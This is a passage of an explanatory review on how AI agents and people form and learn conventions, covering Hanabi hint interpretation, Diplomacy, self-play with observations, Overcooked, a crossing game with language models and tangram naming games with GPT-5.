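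That extra information need not come from a convention. A partner who tends to hint at playable cards also breaks the second condition, and in simulations such partners produced gaps of up to 15.5 points. A gap of zero can also mislead, because an agent that plays only cards it is sure of always has a gap of zero, however much its partner's hints convey.

### People, AI partners and pairs of AI agents

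Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to 425 games between people on the website hanab.live, to 2,040 games between people and AI agents from a 2017 study, and to 4,900 simulated games between AI agents. The table gives the results for the cards people played in the first two sets and for all cards in the third. Full, Intentional and Outer are the three AI partners in the 2017 study.

| Who played the cards | Literal failure probability | Actual failures | Gap, in points |
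|---|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| – with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| – with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| – with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| AI agents with AI partners | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

People in human pairs often played cards that looked risky from the literal information alone, and nearly all of these plays succeeded. On the same turns, the card with the lowest literal failure probability would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the card they chose, so they were not just choosing the card that looked safest.

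The AI pairs mostly avoided risk. About 82% of their plays were certain to succeed based on the literal information alone, so a convention could add nothing to those plays. These agents followed fixed rules, mostly from designs published in 2017, so the −0.6 is weak evidence of what AI agents in general can do.

The two groups of people played on different platforms and may have differed in skill, so the difference between +26.2 and +16.4 need not come from having an AI partner. The comparison between Full, Intentional and Outer is less open to this problem, because the 2017 study drew the AI partner at random for each game. Two participants made more than half of the human plays, but the pattern also holds within individuals. All 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full.

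The three AI partners chose their hints differently. Intentional chooses an action for the person to take and gives the hint most likely to prompt it. Full does the same, and also treats the hints it receives as instructions. Outer gives its partner new information without accounting for how the partner will interpret it. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the person's whole hand (39%, compared with 36% for the other two). But only 44% of the cards it pointed to were playable, compared with 57% for Full and 59% for Intentional. When people responded to a hint by immediately playing a card, the play failed 31% of the time with Outer and about 8% with the other two.

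The most likely explanation is that people took a hint to mean "play this" whichever partner gave it. If so, they made the same mistake as the pedestrian who applies figures for human drivers to a driverless car. The gap doesn't confirm this explanation, because it doesn't distinguish people who read hints as instructions from people who follow a fixed habit that happens to suit their partner.

The contrast is even larger for plays of cards that no hint had pointed to. By the literal calculation, 68.5% of these plays should have failed in human pairs, but only 22.3% did. With AI partners, 72.2% should have failed and 84.3% did. People seem to have been right to look for unspoken messages from other people, but may have been wrong to look for them from these agents.

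A larger gap does not mean better play. Full had a gap of +16.9 on its own plays because it treated people's hints as instructions, but 15.4% of those plays failed. Intentional and Outer had gaps of zero and almost never failed, since they played only cards they were sure of.

### What the off-belief agents learn and what they miss

Agents trained by off-belief learning are a useful comparison because those at each level infer more from past actions than those at the level below. Fukushima and colleagues had the agent at each level play 1,000 games with a copy of itself.

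| Level | Literal failure probability | Actual failures | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

So pairs of AI agents can have nearly as large a gap as human pairs. Agents at the higher levels choose plays that look riskier on a literal reading, yet they fail less often than level 1 agents.

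A follow-up paper, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026), breaks the gap down by situation. About three-quarters of level 5's gap comes from cards it plays immediately after a colour hint has pointed to them. These cards should fail 41.1% of the time, because their numbers are often still unknown, but at level 5 they fail only 0.8% of the time. The agents have in effect learned the convention in the "green" example, that naming a colour means "play this". People have almost the same gap in this situation (+40.9 points, against +40.3 for level 5).

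The difference is sharpest when a hint points to one card and the player responds by playing another. Suppose every stack has reached 1 and a partner points to a 3. The 3 can't be played yet, so the hint would be odd if it were only about that card. Players who share a suitable convention can conclude that their newest card is the 2 that must come first, and play it without any hint about it. Hanabi players call this move a finesse.

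In the 193 human plays that fitted this pattern after a colour hint, the literal failure probability was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of the plays failed. Across all cards played straight after a colour hint to a different card, the literal failure probability exceeded the actual failure rate by 61.3 percentage points for people and 13.7 for level 5. People were also about nine times as likely as level 5 to make such plays.

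The human advantage in each situation is largest when a hint points to a different card, which is where Fukushima and Puphal say it is concentrated, but these plays are rare. When each gap is multiplied by how often its situation occurs, they contribute about 2.2 of the 26.2 points for people and less than 0.1 of the 21.7 for level 5. This accounts for a little under half of the overall difference. People also had a larger gap than level 5 on cards that a hint had pointed to some turns earlier (+16.8 compared with +6.4), and these make up about 41% of people's plays.

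Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to express a finesse. An agent trained this way interprets every past action as if a fixed lower-level agent had taken it, so a hint can mean only what that lower-level agent would have meant by it. If the level 1 agent never hints at one card to signal something about another, the level 2 agent has no reason to look for that meaning, and agents at higher levels may never discover it. Human players don't have to discover it themselves, because the hanab.live community publishes its conventions and teaches them to newcomers. Even pairs with very little recorded experience and only one game together in the data had a gap of about +22 points.

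The human figures therefore describe people who have learned a common system, and casual players might have a much smaller gap. Fukushima and Puphal found nearly the same pattern in a second set of 1,752 human games, but those came from the same website and community. Both papers are preprints from one research group at the Honda Research Institute. Skill doesn't explain the human advantage, since the level 5 agent averages 24.16 points with a copy of itself, while the people in the main set averaged 18.5.

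Reading more into hints is a handicap when the partner doesn't intend the extra meaning. With a level-1 partner, the level-5 agent still tended to play cards straight after a colour hint, and 13.3% of those plays failed. The pair averaged 19.33 points, while two level-1 agents averaged 21.09. To adapt, the level-5 agent would have to detect that its partner's hints are more literal than its own, which its training doesn't prepare it to do.

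### Blocking the conventions

Agents may not need a convention even if the gap is large in the situation where it applies, so Fukushima and Puphal tested this by preventing agents from using particular conventions. Whenever an agent was about to play a card in a chosen situation, the program blocked that play and took the agent's next-best action. Because any interruption can lower the score, they also blocked plays at random, equally often, as a control.

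The first test stopped level 5 from playing a card immediately after a colour hint had pointed to it, and the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. The agents played many of the blocked cards one turn later, with hardly any more failures, so the hint had kept its meaning and the team had mainly lost time. When the agents could never play a card known only by its colour, the score fell by 5.77 points and the gap shrank to +3.5.

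Next, they divided play into narrower situations and blocked the eight that contributed most to the gap. Blocking the largest contributor alone lowered the score by 0.39 points, compared with 0.27 for random blocking at the same rate. The 0.12-point difference could be due to chance. The losses from blocking each of the eight separately added up to 0.77 points, while blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84.

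Fukushima and Puphal suggest that when one way of conveying a message is blocked, the agents use another, so their performance suffers only when the alternatives are blocked too. The joint blocks were also more frequent than the random blocks in the control, so accumulated disruption may explain part of the extra loss in performance. The agents had no chance to retrain, and a team that could adapt would probably lose less. The finesse remains untested because no level uses it often enough for blocking it to make a difference.

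### Which partners people prefer

An agent's score doesn't show whether people would want to play with it again. Fukushima and colleagues report that *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), by Ho Chit Siu and others, found that people preferred rule-based agents to agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), even though the scores were similar. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) says that designers of rule-based agents often build in human conventions and a model of what the human partner will think.

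Taking account of what a hint will imply seems to make an agent come across as more human. In a 2019 study that Fukushima and colleagues describe, 41% of people whose AI partner did this thought they were playing with a person, compared with 24% of those whose partner chose hints for the amount of information they gave. Meta AI says that many players found its off-belief agents more intuitive than earlier ones, but gives no figures.

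*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) looked for properties of an agent that predict whether people will like it. The researchers measured how a range of agents behaved in games with one another, then had 241 people play with eight of them. These eight included rule-based agents, an other-play agent, off-belief agents at three levels, and one that moved at random. The human-AI team's final score only weakly predicted which partners people preferred. It was a worse predictor than how varied the agent's actions were, how well it worked with other AI agents, and how often its moves were clearly sensible or clearly senseless, given what it knew.

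The last of these helps explain why people dislike private codes. Taken literally, discarding a card that one knows to be playable is a blunder. A self-play agent might do it as a signal that its training partner would understand, but a human partner would see only the wasted card. Siu and colleagues conclude that training should discourage moves that look irrational to people, as well as reward a high score. Their results are correlations across only eight agents, so researchers still need to test whether people would prefer an agent trained this way. They are also still working out how to measure what people think of such partners. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires for this, drawing partly on games in which 94 people each played with another person, a rule-based agent and an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one.

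## How can an AI agent learn the conventions people already use?

People who join the hanab.live community can read its conventions before they play, but few other groups publish theirs. Nobody can give a driverless car a full list of the ways local drivers and pedestrians settle who goes first. The car can't deduce these conventions, because they could just as well have been different, so it needs evidence of what people do. Researchers have several methods for supplying that evidence, which differ in how much they need and what they assume about people.

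### Copying what people do

The simplest method is to train a model to imitate the choices people made in many recorded situations. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained such a model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and often need one another's support. They used the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk and can signal only through their moves. The model learned from more than 150,000 human games, and few human activities have left records on that scale.

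Even with so much data, a model trained to imitate people tends to perform worse than they do. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports this result for chess, Go and Diplomacy. This is probably because a small error takes the model into a situation that nobody in the records faced, where it has nothing to copy.

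### Adding a few observations to self-play

An agent trained by self-play gets plenty of practice at recovering from its errors, but it may learn to drive safely on the wrong side of the road. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, combine the two methods. In training, the agent tries to maximise

score in self-play + w × sum of log P(observed action | situation)

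The sum runs over a small set of observations of the group the agent will join. Each term is 0 if the agent is certain to do what the person did, and falls as that becomes less likely. The weight w sets how much the observations count.

In a small game that shows the effect, two cars meet on a wide road, and each keeps to its left or its right. They get 1 point if they make the same choice and 0 if they don't. Suppose the agent keeps right with probability p. With an exact copy as its partner, it scores p² + (1 − p)² on average, which is lowest at p = 0.5 and reaches 1 at p = 0 and p = 1. Training raises the score in small steps, so the agent learns to keep right if it starts above 0.5 and left if it starts below. If the starting value is random, the agent learns the wrong side in half of all training runs.

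Now suppose w is 0.1 and the agent's designers have watched some local drivers, who all kept right. Each observation adds 0.1 × log p to the objective, which penalizes a low p.

| Drivers observed | Starting values of p that lead to keeping right | Share of random starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | Above 0.44 | 56% |
| 2 | Above 0.36 | 64% |
| 3 | All | 100% |

A convention's "basin of attraction" is the set of starting points from which learning leads to that convention. For a simpler learning rule, Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that starting from the observed actions never shrinks the basin of the group's convention and can enlarge it. The proof covers games in which following a convention becomes more worthwhile the more consistently one's partner follows it.

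Copying three drivers would work just as well in this game, because it has only one situation. But if the agent also had to enter a roundabout, which none of the observations cover, an imitator would have nothing to copy. In self-play, agents that keep right on the approach would soon find that they crash less if they also go round anticlockwise.

Lerer and Peysakhovich found the same advantage in a simulated town, where ten cars earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another car. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. A new agent could learn which side its future group used from 20 observations, two for each car. An agent that only imitated those observations drove badly.

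In another experiment, a speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to, a setup that allows 6,840 codes. Imitation was enough for the speaker, who had only three cases to learn, but it failed badly for the listener, who also had to learn to move around. The combined method worked with relatively few observations.

Observing others can even lead an agent to a convention it would hardly ever find by itself. In a Stag Hunt on a grid, each hunter got 5 points if both reached the stag together and 1 point for a plant gathered alone. Self-play never produced joint hunting, because gathering plants earns more points than hunting while the partner is still learning. After observing a moderate number of moves by agents that hunted, new agents often learned to hunt too.

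All the partners in these experiments were artificial. Lerer and Peysakhovich also assume that the group already has a stable convention and that nobody gains by departing from it. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) adds that starting self-play from a model trained on the observations can only improve the odds of learning the right convention. In a game as complicated as Diplomacy, this improvement was not enough.

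### Staying close to human play

An earlier Diplomacy agent, DORA, learned by self-play without human data. It became superhuman in a two-player version, where a sound strategy doesn't depend on sharing the opponent's conventions. In the seven-player game, it did well only with copies of itself. Starting its training from a model trained to imitate human play helped, but Bakhtin and colleagues found that the agent still drifted away from strategies compatible with people's.

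They therefore penalise departures from human play throughout training and again whenever the agent plans a move. The agent looks for the mixture of moves that maximises

expected value − λ × distance from human play

An imitation model supplies the estimate of human play. The distance (technically the Kullback–Leibler divergence) grows as the agent shifts towards moves that people rarely make. Once the search has settled, the agent's choices follow this rule:

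P(move) ∝ P(a person would choose it) × exp(value of the move / λ)

Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, and the search estimates that B is worth 0.5 more. With λ at 1, the agent chooses B 29% of the time. With λ at 0.1, it chooses B 97% of the time. If the two moves are worth the same, it chooses each as often as people do, whatever λ is. The agent therefore follows human habits when moves are equally good, which is where conventions matter most. It can still depart from a habit that the search shows to be a clear mistake.

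Bakhtin and colleagues use a range of λ values to model the players, since some people stick to habit more than others. The agent itself plays with a low λ, so it looks for the best response to the fairly human moves it expects from the others. They entered two versions, named Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one AI agent and six people, all anonymous. Both versions had a higher average score than any other player who played more than two games. The method needs a good imitation model, though, so it suits activities with plentiful records.

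### Practising with many partners

Researchers who have no such records can train an agent with a variety of artificial partners. Much of the early evidence comes from Overcooked, the kitchen game that Berberian and colleagues later used to test announced plans. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced a simplified research version in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps and serve the soup for 20 points. The cooks have to divide up the work and keep out of each other's way.

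Fictitious co-play (2021) trains several agents by self-play and saves copies at different stages to represent partners of different skill. A final agent then practises with all of them. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes how this can fail. In a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, a person who disliked onions might reasonably pick up only tomatoes. The agent ignored this pattern and added onions, which produced mixed soups worth no points. Its training partners had differed in skill, but all had learned by playing for points, so it had never practised with a partner who had personal preferences.

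Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, use varied partners to separate what the task requires from what a particular partner happens to prefer. A basketball player who joins a new team has to learn its hand signals but doesn't have to learn to dribble again. Their agent has a task module, which it uses with everyone, and a separate module for each partner:

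P(action) ∝ task module's probability × partner module's probability

Training pushes the task module towards the average of the agent's best responses to all its partners. Suppose two players each pull one of four levers and can score only if they pull the same one. In situation A, only lever 1 scores. In situation B, levers 2 and 4 earn the same score, and half of the training partners use each. The task module learns to pull lever 1 in A and to split evenly between 2 and 4 in B. With a new partner, the agent keeps this module and only has to find out which lever the partner uses in B. If the new partner module learns to favour lever 4 over lever 2 by nine to one, the agent pulls lever 4 in 90% of its turns in B.

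The agent has to know which partner it is playing with. Shih and colleagues also assume that a partner's choice in one situation gives no information about their choices in others. Their assumption is wrong for many real conventions. For example, a driver who keeps right on a straight road will almost certainly go round a roundabout anticlockwise.

### Leading as well as following

An agent that has practised only with inflexible partners learns to give way to whatever they do. A new cook who does this in a restaurant kitchen will fit in, but will never find out that the others would have been happy to work in a better way. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, train agents to find out, in three steps:

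1. They train many agents by self-play, pair them all with one another, and group those that do well with the same partners. Each group stands for one convention.
2. They train a second set of agents to adapt to their partners, but each of these practises with only some of the conventions.
3. They train the final agent with partners of both kinds. To score well, it has to find the best convention that each partner can follow.

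The researchers tested the method on three tasks: matching one of eight actions over 20 rounds, meeting at one of six landmarks, and building an object together by one of five methods. The table shows scores when every convention had a different value. A score of 100 would mean always using the best convention, which many of the test partners couldn't do. "Best rival" is the highest score among seven versions of earlier methods, including fictitious co-play.

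| Task | Inflexible partners: ConventionPlay | Inflexible partners: best rival | Adaptable partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptable partners: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 36.6 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 60.6 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Building an object | 44.7 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 14.5 |

The gap was widest in the building task, where the rival agents and their partners often got stuck because each waited for the other to commit to a method. However, exploring can also lower scores. Sriraman and colleagues put the loss with inflexible partners at 0–5%, but in a version of the building task where only some conventions differed in value, their agent scored 74.3 while the best rival scored 81.3.

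In the matching game, when a partner never moved from the worst convention, the ConventionPlay agent tried alternatives for three to six rounds before adopting it, while most of the agents it was compared with took one to three. A person might interpret the extra rounds as incompetence or stubbornness, but the study doesn't show whether people would, because all its partners were artificial. Sriraman and colleagues do consider human partners when they criticise other-play, which avoids arbitrary conventions. They argue that people don't always settle on the option that stands out, even when there is one.

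### Stating the principles directly

None of these methods produces a convention that can be written down. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead tried to extract explicit principles from human behaviour and give them to a language model.

They built a screen game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, on straight paths that cross. Players can change only their speed, and a game lasts about six seconds. Both start with 50 points and lose about 17 for each second they spend accelerating or braking. The first to cross gains 50. If they collide, the vehicle's player scores −100 and the pedestrian's −150. A pair's combined score can therefore be at most 150, and it is −250 if they collide.

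The 96 participants came in groups of three. In each round, two of them played each other while the third played a simple robot, and nobody knew who their opponent was. This produced 3,456 games between people.

Yang and colleagues then tested five language models: GPT-5.4-Mini, Llama-4-Maverick, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite. These are light, fast models, so the results don't show what the strongest models could do. They were still too slow to play live, so each model took over from a human player at 6,924 points in the recorded games and controlled that player's speed for two seconds, while the other player moved as recorded. A neural network trained on the human games estimated how likely the pair were to collide and how likely the model was to cross first.

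When given only a description of the game, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama ran a higher risk of collision than people did, without going first more often. Doubao went first more often than people but also took more risk. GPT was safer than people but gave way too much. Asking the models to predict the other player's movement before acting made little difference. Telling them to fear collisions made them safer but too cautious.

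To find out what the models lacked, Yang and colleagues sorted the human games by the pair's combined score and compared the good ones with the bad. They identified three principles:

- **The outcome becomes predictable early.** The neural network estimates the probabilities that the pedestrian crosses first, that the vehicle does, and that they collide. The uncertainty is −sum of p × log₂ p. It is 1.58 when all three outcomes are equally likely and 0.57 when one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each. In the best games it fell quickly, while before collisions it stayed high until late.
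- **The players' priorities are complementary.** One presses ahead while the other gives way. Yang and colleagues give each player an angle from 0° (self-interested) to 90° (altruistic). The two angles added up to about 90° in good games and to less when both players raced ahead.
- **Both players recognise who has the advantage.** Whoever starts closer or faster tends to go first. The vehicle also went first more often from an even start, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to its smaller penalty for a collision.

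The angles depend only on the players' speeds, so they don't directly measure how much either player cares about the other. By the paper's formula, the angles of two players who both hold an average speed also add up to 90°, even if the players are about to collide. The second principle therefore can't detect every conflict without the others.

Yang and colleagues wrote the principles into the prompt as instructions. For example, the model had to break the deadlock with a clear action once the accumulated uncertainty passed 5.27, the amount that builds up in about 3.3 seconds when all three outcomes are equally likely. With this prompt, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama had a lower collision risk than people and went first about as often. The prompt also included the current uncertainty and angles, which the other prompts left out, so this extra information may explain part of the improvement.

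For a live test, the researchers trained small, fast networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under each of the four prompts. Another 24 people played 72 games each, divided equally among the four networks. People and the network based on the three principles together scored nearly four times as much as people and the network based on the plain description, and 43% more than two people playing together.

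The fourfold difference mostly reflects how badly the plain version did in a game with such a heavy penalty for each collision. Pairs scored only 12% more when the agent was given the three principles than when it was told to fear collisions. The published percentages imply that pairs with the agent told to fear collisions still outscored human pairs by about 28%. They also imply that most of the gain over human pairs went to the people. Participants averaged 68 points with the principled agent, roughly 60% more than people earned with one another, while the agent earned 24% more.

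### Rules or examples?

Yang and colleagues also trained four networks to imitate the human players, using the same design. None scored as well as the principled agent in games between artificial players. The network trained only on the best human games did worse than those also trained on poorer ones, presumably because its training games included no recoveries from a bad start. Yang and colleagues conclude that networks can't learn the logic of human coordination by imitation.

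That conclusion is too strong, because their principled agent was itself an imitator. It had learned to copy DeepSeek's decisions from positions, speeds and timing, without access to the prompt, the uncertainty or the angles. Imitation can evidently pass on good coordination if the examples are good and consistent enough. The human examples were noisier, and a network that copies ordinary players is unlikely to do much better than they do. The networks that imitated humans also never played against people, so it is unknown how they would have compared in the live test.

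A further experiment trained two agents by trial and error, one for its own score and one with added rewards for following the principles. The second collided less and had the highest scores of all ten agents compared. But it was also rewarded for the pair's combined score, and its penalty for collision risk had twice the weight, so the experiment can't show how much the principles contributed.

Stated rules are useful because a designer can read them, remove one and see what changes. When Yang and colleagues did this, they found that recognising advantage added little against recordings of people but mattered when an agent played a copy of itself. Two identical agents need some difference between their positions to decide which should go first. Driverless cars running the same software would face this problem every day.

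But the three principles are not conventions in Lewis's sense. An early, clear outcome and complementary roles would help almost any two people who meet at a crossing, in any country. Only the instruction that vehicles should be more assertive favours one workable arrangement over another, and it follows from penalties the experimenters chose. The same instruction would be dangerous at a British zebra crossing, where drivers must give way to someone already on it. These general principles are worth writing into an agent, but it still needs to observe the people it will meet to learn their local conventions. The traffic simulation suggests that it may not need many observations.

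The setting also limits how far the results apply to real streets. Players couldn't make eye contact, wave or step back, and they risked losing points instead of being injured. In the first experiment, pay depended on how each player's total ranked against everyone else's, so it rewarded beating people as well as cooperating with them. One team in Beijing ran both experiments, and people elsewhere may resolve the same encounters differently.

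### Does a good score mean that people understand the agent?

An agent can score well by understanding people even if they don't understand it. If it predicts what a pedestrian will do and gets out of the way, the pedestrian hardly has to think about the agent. Diplodocus did very well against people in a largely competitive game, where being easy to predict could be a disadvantage.

In the pedestrian game, people's scores suggest that they understood the agent to some extent. They lost points whenever they changed speed, so they would have scored poorly if they couldn't predict its movements. But Yang and colleagues didn't report asking participants what they expected the agent to do. They measured predictability with a neural network trained on thousands of games, which may be able to predict outcomes that a person can't. Participants also believed that they might be playing other people,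 so they could apply their usual expectations to the agent's movements. People who knew it was a machine might have been more hesitant or more willing to test it.

Some Overcooked studies have treated people's understanding of the AI as a separate question. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), people played with each AI partner and then used seven-point scales to rate, among other things, how consistently it acted, how human-like its actions were and how much they trusted its decisions. The experiment in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) added arrows to the kitchen that showed where the AI cook would probably go next. If both cooks try to enter the same square, neither moves, so a player who can't anticipate the partner loses time.

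Ratings measure people's impressions of an agent, which may differ from how well people can predict its actions. Researchers could test prediction directly by stopping the pedestrian game after two seconds and asking who will cross first. Faria and colleagues did something similar when they had viewers stop a video once they thought they knew a robot's destination.

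## Can people and language models form new conventions together?

The agents in the last section learned conventions that people already had. People also create new ones during a conversation when they repeatedly mention something that has no name. Psychologists study this with a two-player game. Both players see the same set of tangrams, which are silhouettes built from triangles and other simple shapes. One player, the director, describes a tangram, and the other, the matcher, tries to pick it out.

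Tangrams have no standard names, and two people often describe the same one quite differently (*A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data*, 2026). A director may begin with a whole sentence about a shape that looks like a dinosaur. If the matcher picks the right one, the director can say less next time, and soon "the dinosaur" is enough. The matcher can contribute too. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a pair who had to match pictures of baskets. By the third round, they were calling one basket "scary rodent", a name that came partly from the matcher.

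A name like this is a convention in Lewis's sense on a very small scale. Another name would have worked just as well, and both players know they share this one because both took part in the earlier rounds. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research showing that each pair's names become stable while the names used by different pairs grow less alike. Many psychologists call such a name a "conceptual pact" and reserve "convention" for what a whole community shares.

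In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), 163 pairs of players improved more on tangrams they had discussed repeatedly than on control tangrams. Practice might also make players better, but it wouldn't explain this difference on its own.

### GPT-5 as a partner

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can form new conventions with GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text. They recruited 168 students, of whom 109 finished the first experiment. Each pair had the same ten tangrams for 50 rounds, so every tangram came up five times. The players swapped roles after each round, and both saw which tangram was correct. Nobody told the students whether their partner was human.

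| | Two people | Two copies of GPT-5 | A person and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, first ten rounds | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Correct choices, last ten rounds | 93% | 99% | About 70% |
| Words per description, first ten rounds | 20 | 58 | In between |
| Words per description, last ten rounds | 6 | 56 | About 30 |
| Overlap in wording, last ten rounds | 0.43 | About 0.86 | 0.30 |

Overlap is the number of different words that two successive descriptions of a tangram share, divided by the total number of different words in the two. If "ice skater on one leg" becomes "ice skater", the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4, even though the director added no new words. People kept shortening their descriptions, so the measure understates how consistent they were. Copies of GPT-5 scored high because they repeated long descriptions.

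People and GPT-5 also described the tangrams differently. Human pairs compared 68% of them to something familiar, such as an ice skater, and described 12% purely as arrangements of shapes. Two copies of GPT-5 compared 5% to something familiar and described 38% purely as shapes, and most of their other descriptions mixed the two.

Most directors changed their descriptions less after their partner chose correctly than after a wrong choice. GPT-5 did this with a copy of itself, but not detectably when directing a person (p = 0.307). People often proposed a short name that GPT-5 then didn't use.

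### Shorter messages were not enough

In the second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Of the 142 participants, 64 formed 32 human pairs and the other 78 each played a game with GPT-5, which had the new prompt in half of those games.

Messages in those games were as short as those in the human pairs. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the original prompt (p = 0.04), but accuracy and overlap in wording were both still well below the level of human pairs. Long messages therefore can't be the whole explanation for the gap. Other differences had also shrunk, as analogies now made up 53% of descriptions and GPT-5 had started to reuse wording that worked.

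Suspicion of AI is not a convincing explanation either. With the new prompt, 59% of people believed their partner was human, compared with 12% under the original prompt, yet they still did much worse than human pairs.

Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt were accurate, consistent and brief. This result is less impressive because Jones and colleagues had adjusted the prompt by watching copies of GPT-5 play each other. They didn't tune it on games with people, so a different prompt may work better when a person plays with the model.

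### Different habits or poor vision?

Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need compatible ways of interpreting the pictures as well as a similar style. If GPT-5 calls a tangram "leaping dancer" where a person sees a man kicking a ball, the short name doesn't help the person find it, though a longer description that mentioned the diamond-shaped head might. Another copy of GPT-5 would probably see the dancer too.

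Shared habits can't be enough, though. Two copies of GPT-5 should have all the same habits, but they got only 56% right in the first ten rounds, far less than two human strangers did. They did well only after some feedback.

A simpler possibility is that the model processes images of tangrams poorly. Vaduguru and colleagues found that Gemma-3-12B, a smaller Google model, couldn't give different tangrams distinct descriptions until they retrained the part that processes images. GPT-5's copies reached 99%, but they may not have needed to recognise the tangrams well. Both players are shown the right answer after each round, so a matcher can store which tangram went with a long description and choose it again when the same words recur. Vaduguru and colleagues shuffled the pictures when they trained their own matcher, to block a similar shortcut. Storing the words would help much less with a person,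 whose descriptions change and get shorter.

The tangram games don't show which of the two explanations is right. Researchers could ask GPT-5 simple questions about the pictures, such as which way a triangle points. If it answered these correctly but still couldn't tell which tangram people meant by "the dancer", poor vision probably wouldn't explain the failure.

Poor vision doesn't fully explain why models fail to shorten their descriptions. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that leading language models also failed to develop short expressions when players described words instead of pictures. Further training shortened the models' messages by up to 26%.

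### Two studies with different results

The experiments by Zeng and Vaduguru seem to contradict Jones and colleagues, but they also set different tasks.

| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | Vaduguru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Ten tangrams | 12 baskets, plus four extra for the matcher | Four tangrams or four photographs |
| Who describes | The players take turns | One player throughout | The model throughout |
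| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma-3-12B with special training |
| Two AI players | Improve | Get worse | Improve (tested with photographs) |
| A person and an AI | Improve a little, but stay poor | Stay poor or get worse | Improve |

In the basket game, the players could chat freely, and the director had to describe all 12 baskets in a set order. Over four rounds, the accuracy of human pairs rose from 80% to more than 90%, while the accuracy of GPT-5.2 pairs fell from 92% to 77%. When GPT-5.2 was the director and a person was its partner, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points a round. Some people tried asking questions and then gave up.

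Part of the decline came from GPT-5.2 losing its place in the list and describing baskets in the wrong order. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by marking one tangram at a time. Zeng and colleagues had also turned off the model's reasoning to make it reply quickly. When they turned reasoning on, pairs of GPT-5.2 got at least 10 of the 12 baskets right in every round. Zeng and colleagues see no sign of common ground in these results because accuracy didn't rise steadily, but pairs that begin with 11 or 12 correct have almost no room to improve.

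In a follow-up, Zeng and colleagues paired different AI models. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished at 50%, whichever model directed. GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 finished at 8% with one assignment of roles and 63% with the roles swapped. Each combination was run at most twice, so the exact figures are very uncertain. The results suggest that the difficulty also arises between different models, not only between people and machines. This fits the idea that partners need shared habits, but also the idea that the models see the pictures differently.

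Vaduguru and colleagues showed that training can produce short names that people understand. They had Gemma generate four descriptions of a picture and tested them on a model playing the matcher. They then trained Gemma to prefer the shortest successful description over longer or failed ones. In tangram games with people, its messages became 29% shorter and its success rate rose by 27%. When they rewarded only success, the model repeated its long messages, and when they rewarded only brevity, a simulated matcher did little better than guessing.

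Unlike GPT-5, this model had its image processing retrained using descriptions written by people, so it had probably learned to see tangrams more as they do. It also never had to understand a name a person had invented. People can evidently learn a model's names under these conditions, but two people can each learn the names the other invents.

### Did the AI pairs make conventions at all?

Two copies of a model may use the same words because they have agreed on them, or because they would have said the same thing to anyone. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two explanations. They recorded 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies playing a tangram game and compared them with 42 human pairs. They then made artificial pairs by combining one pair's descriptions with another pair's descriptions of the same tangram.

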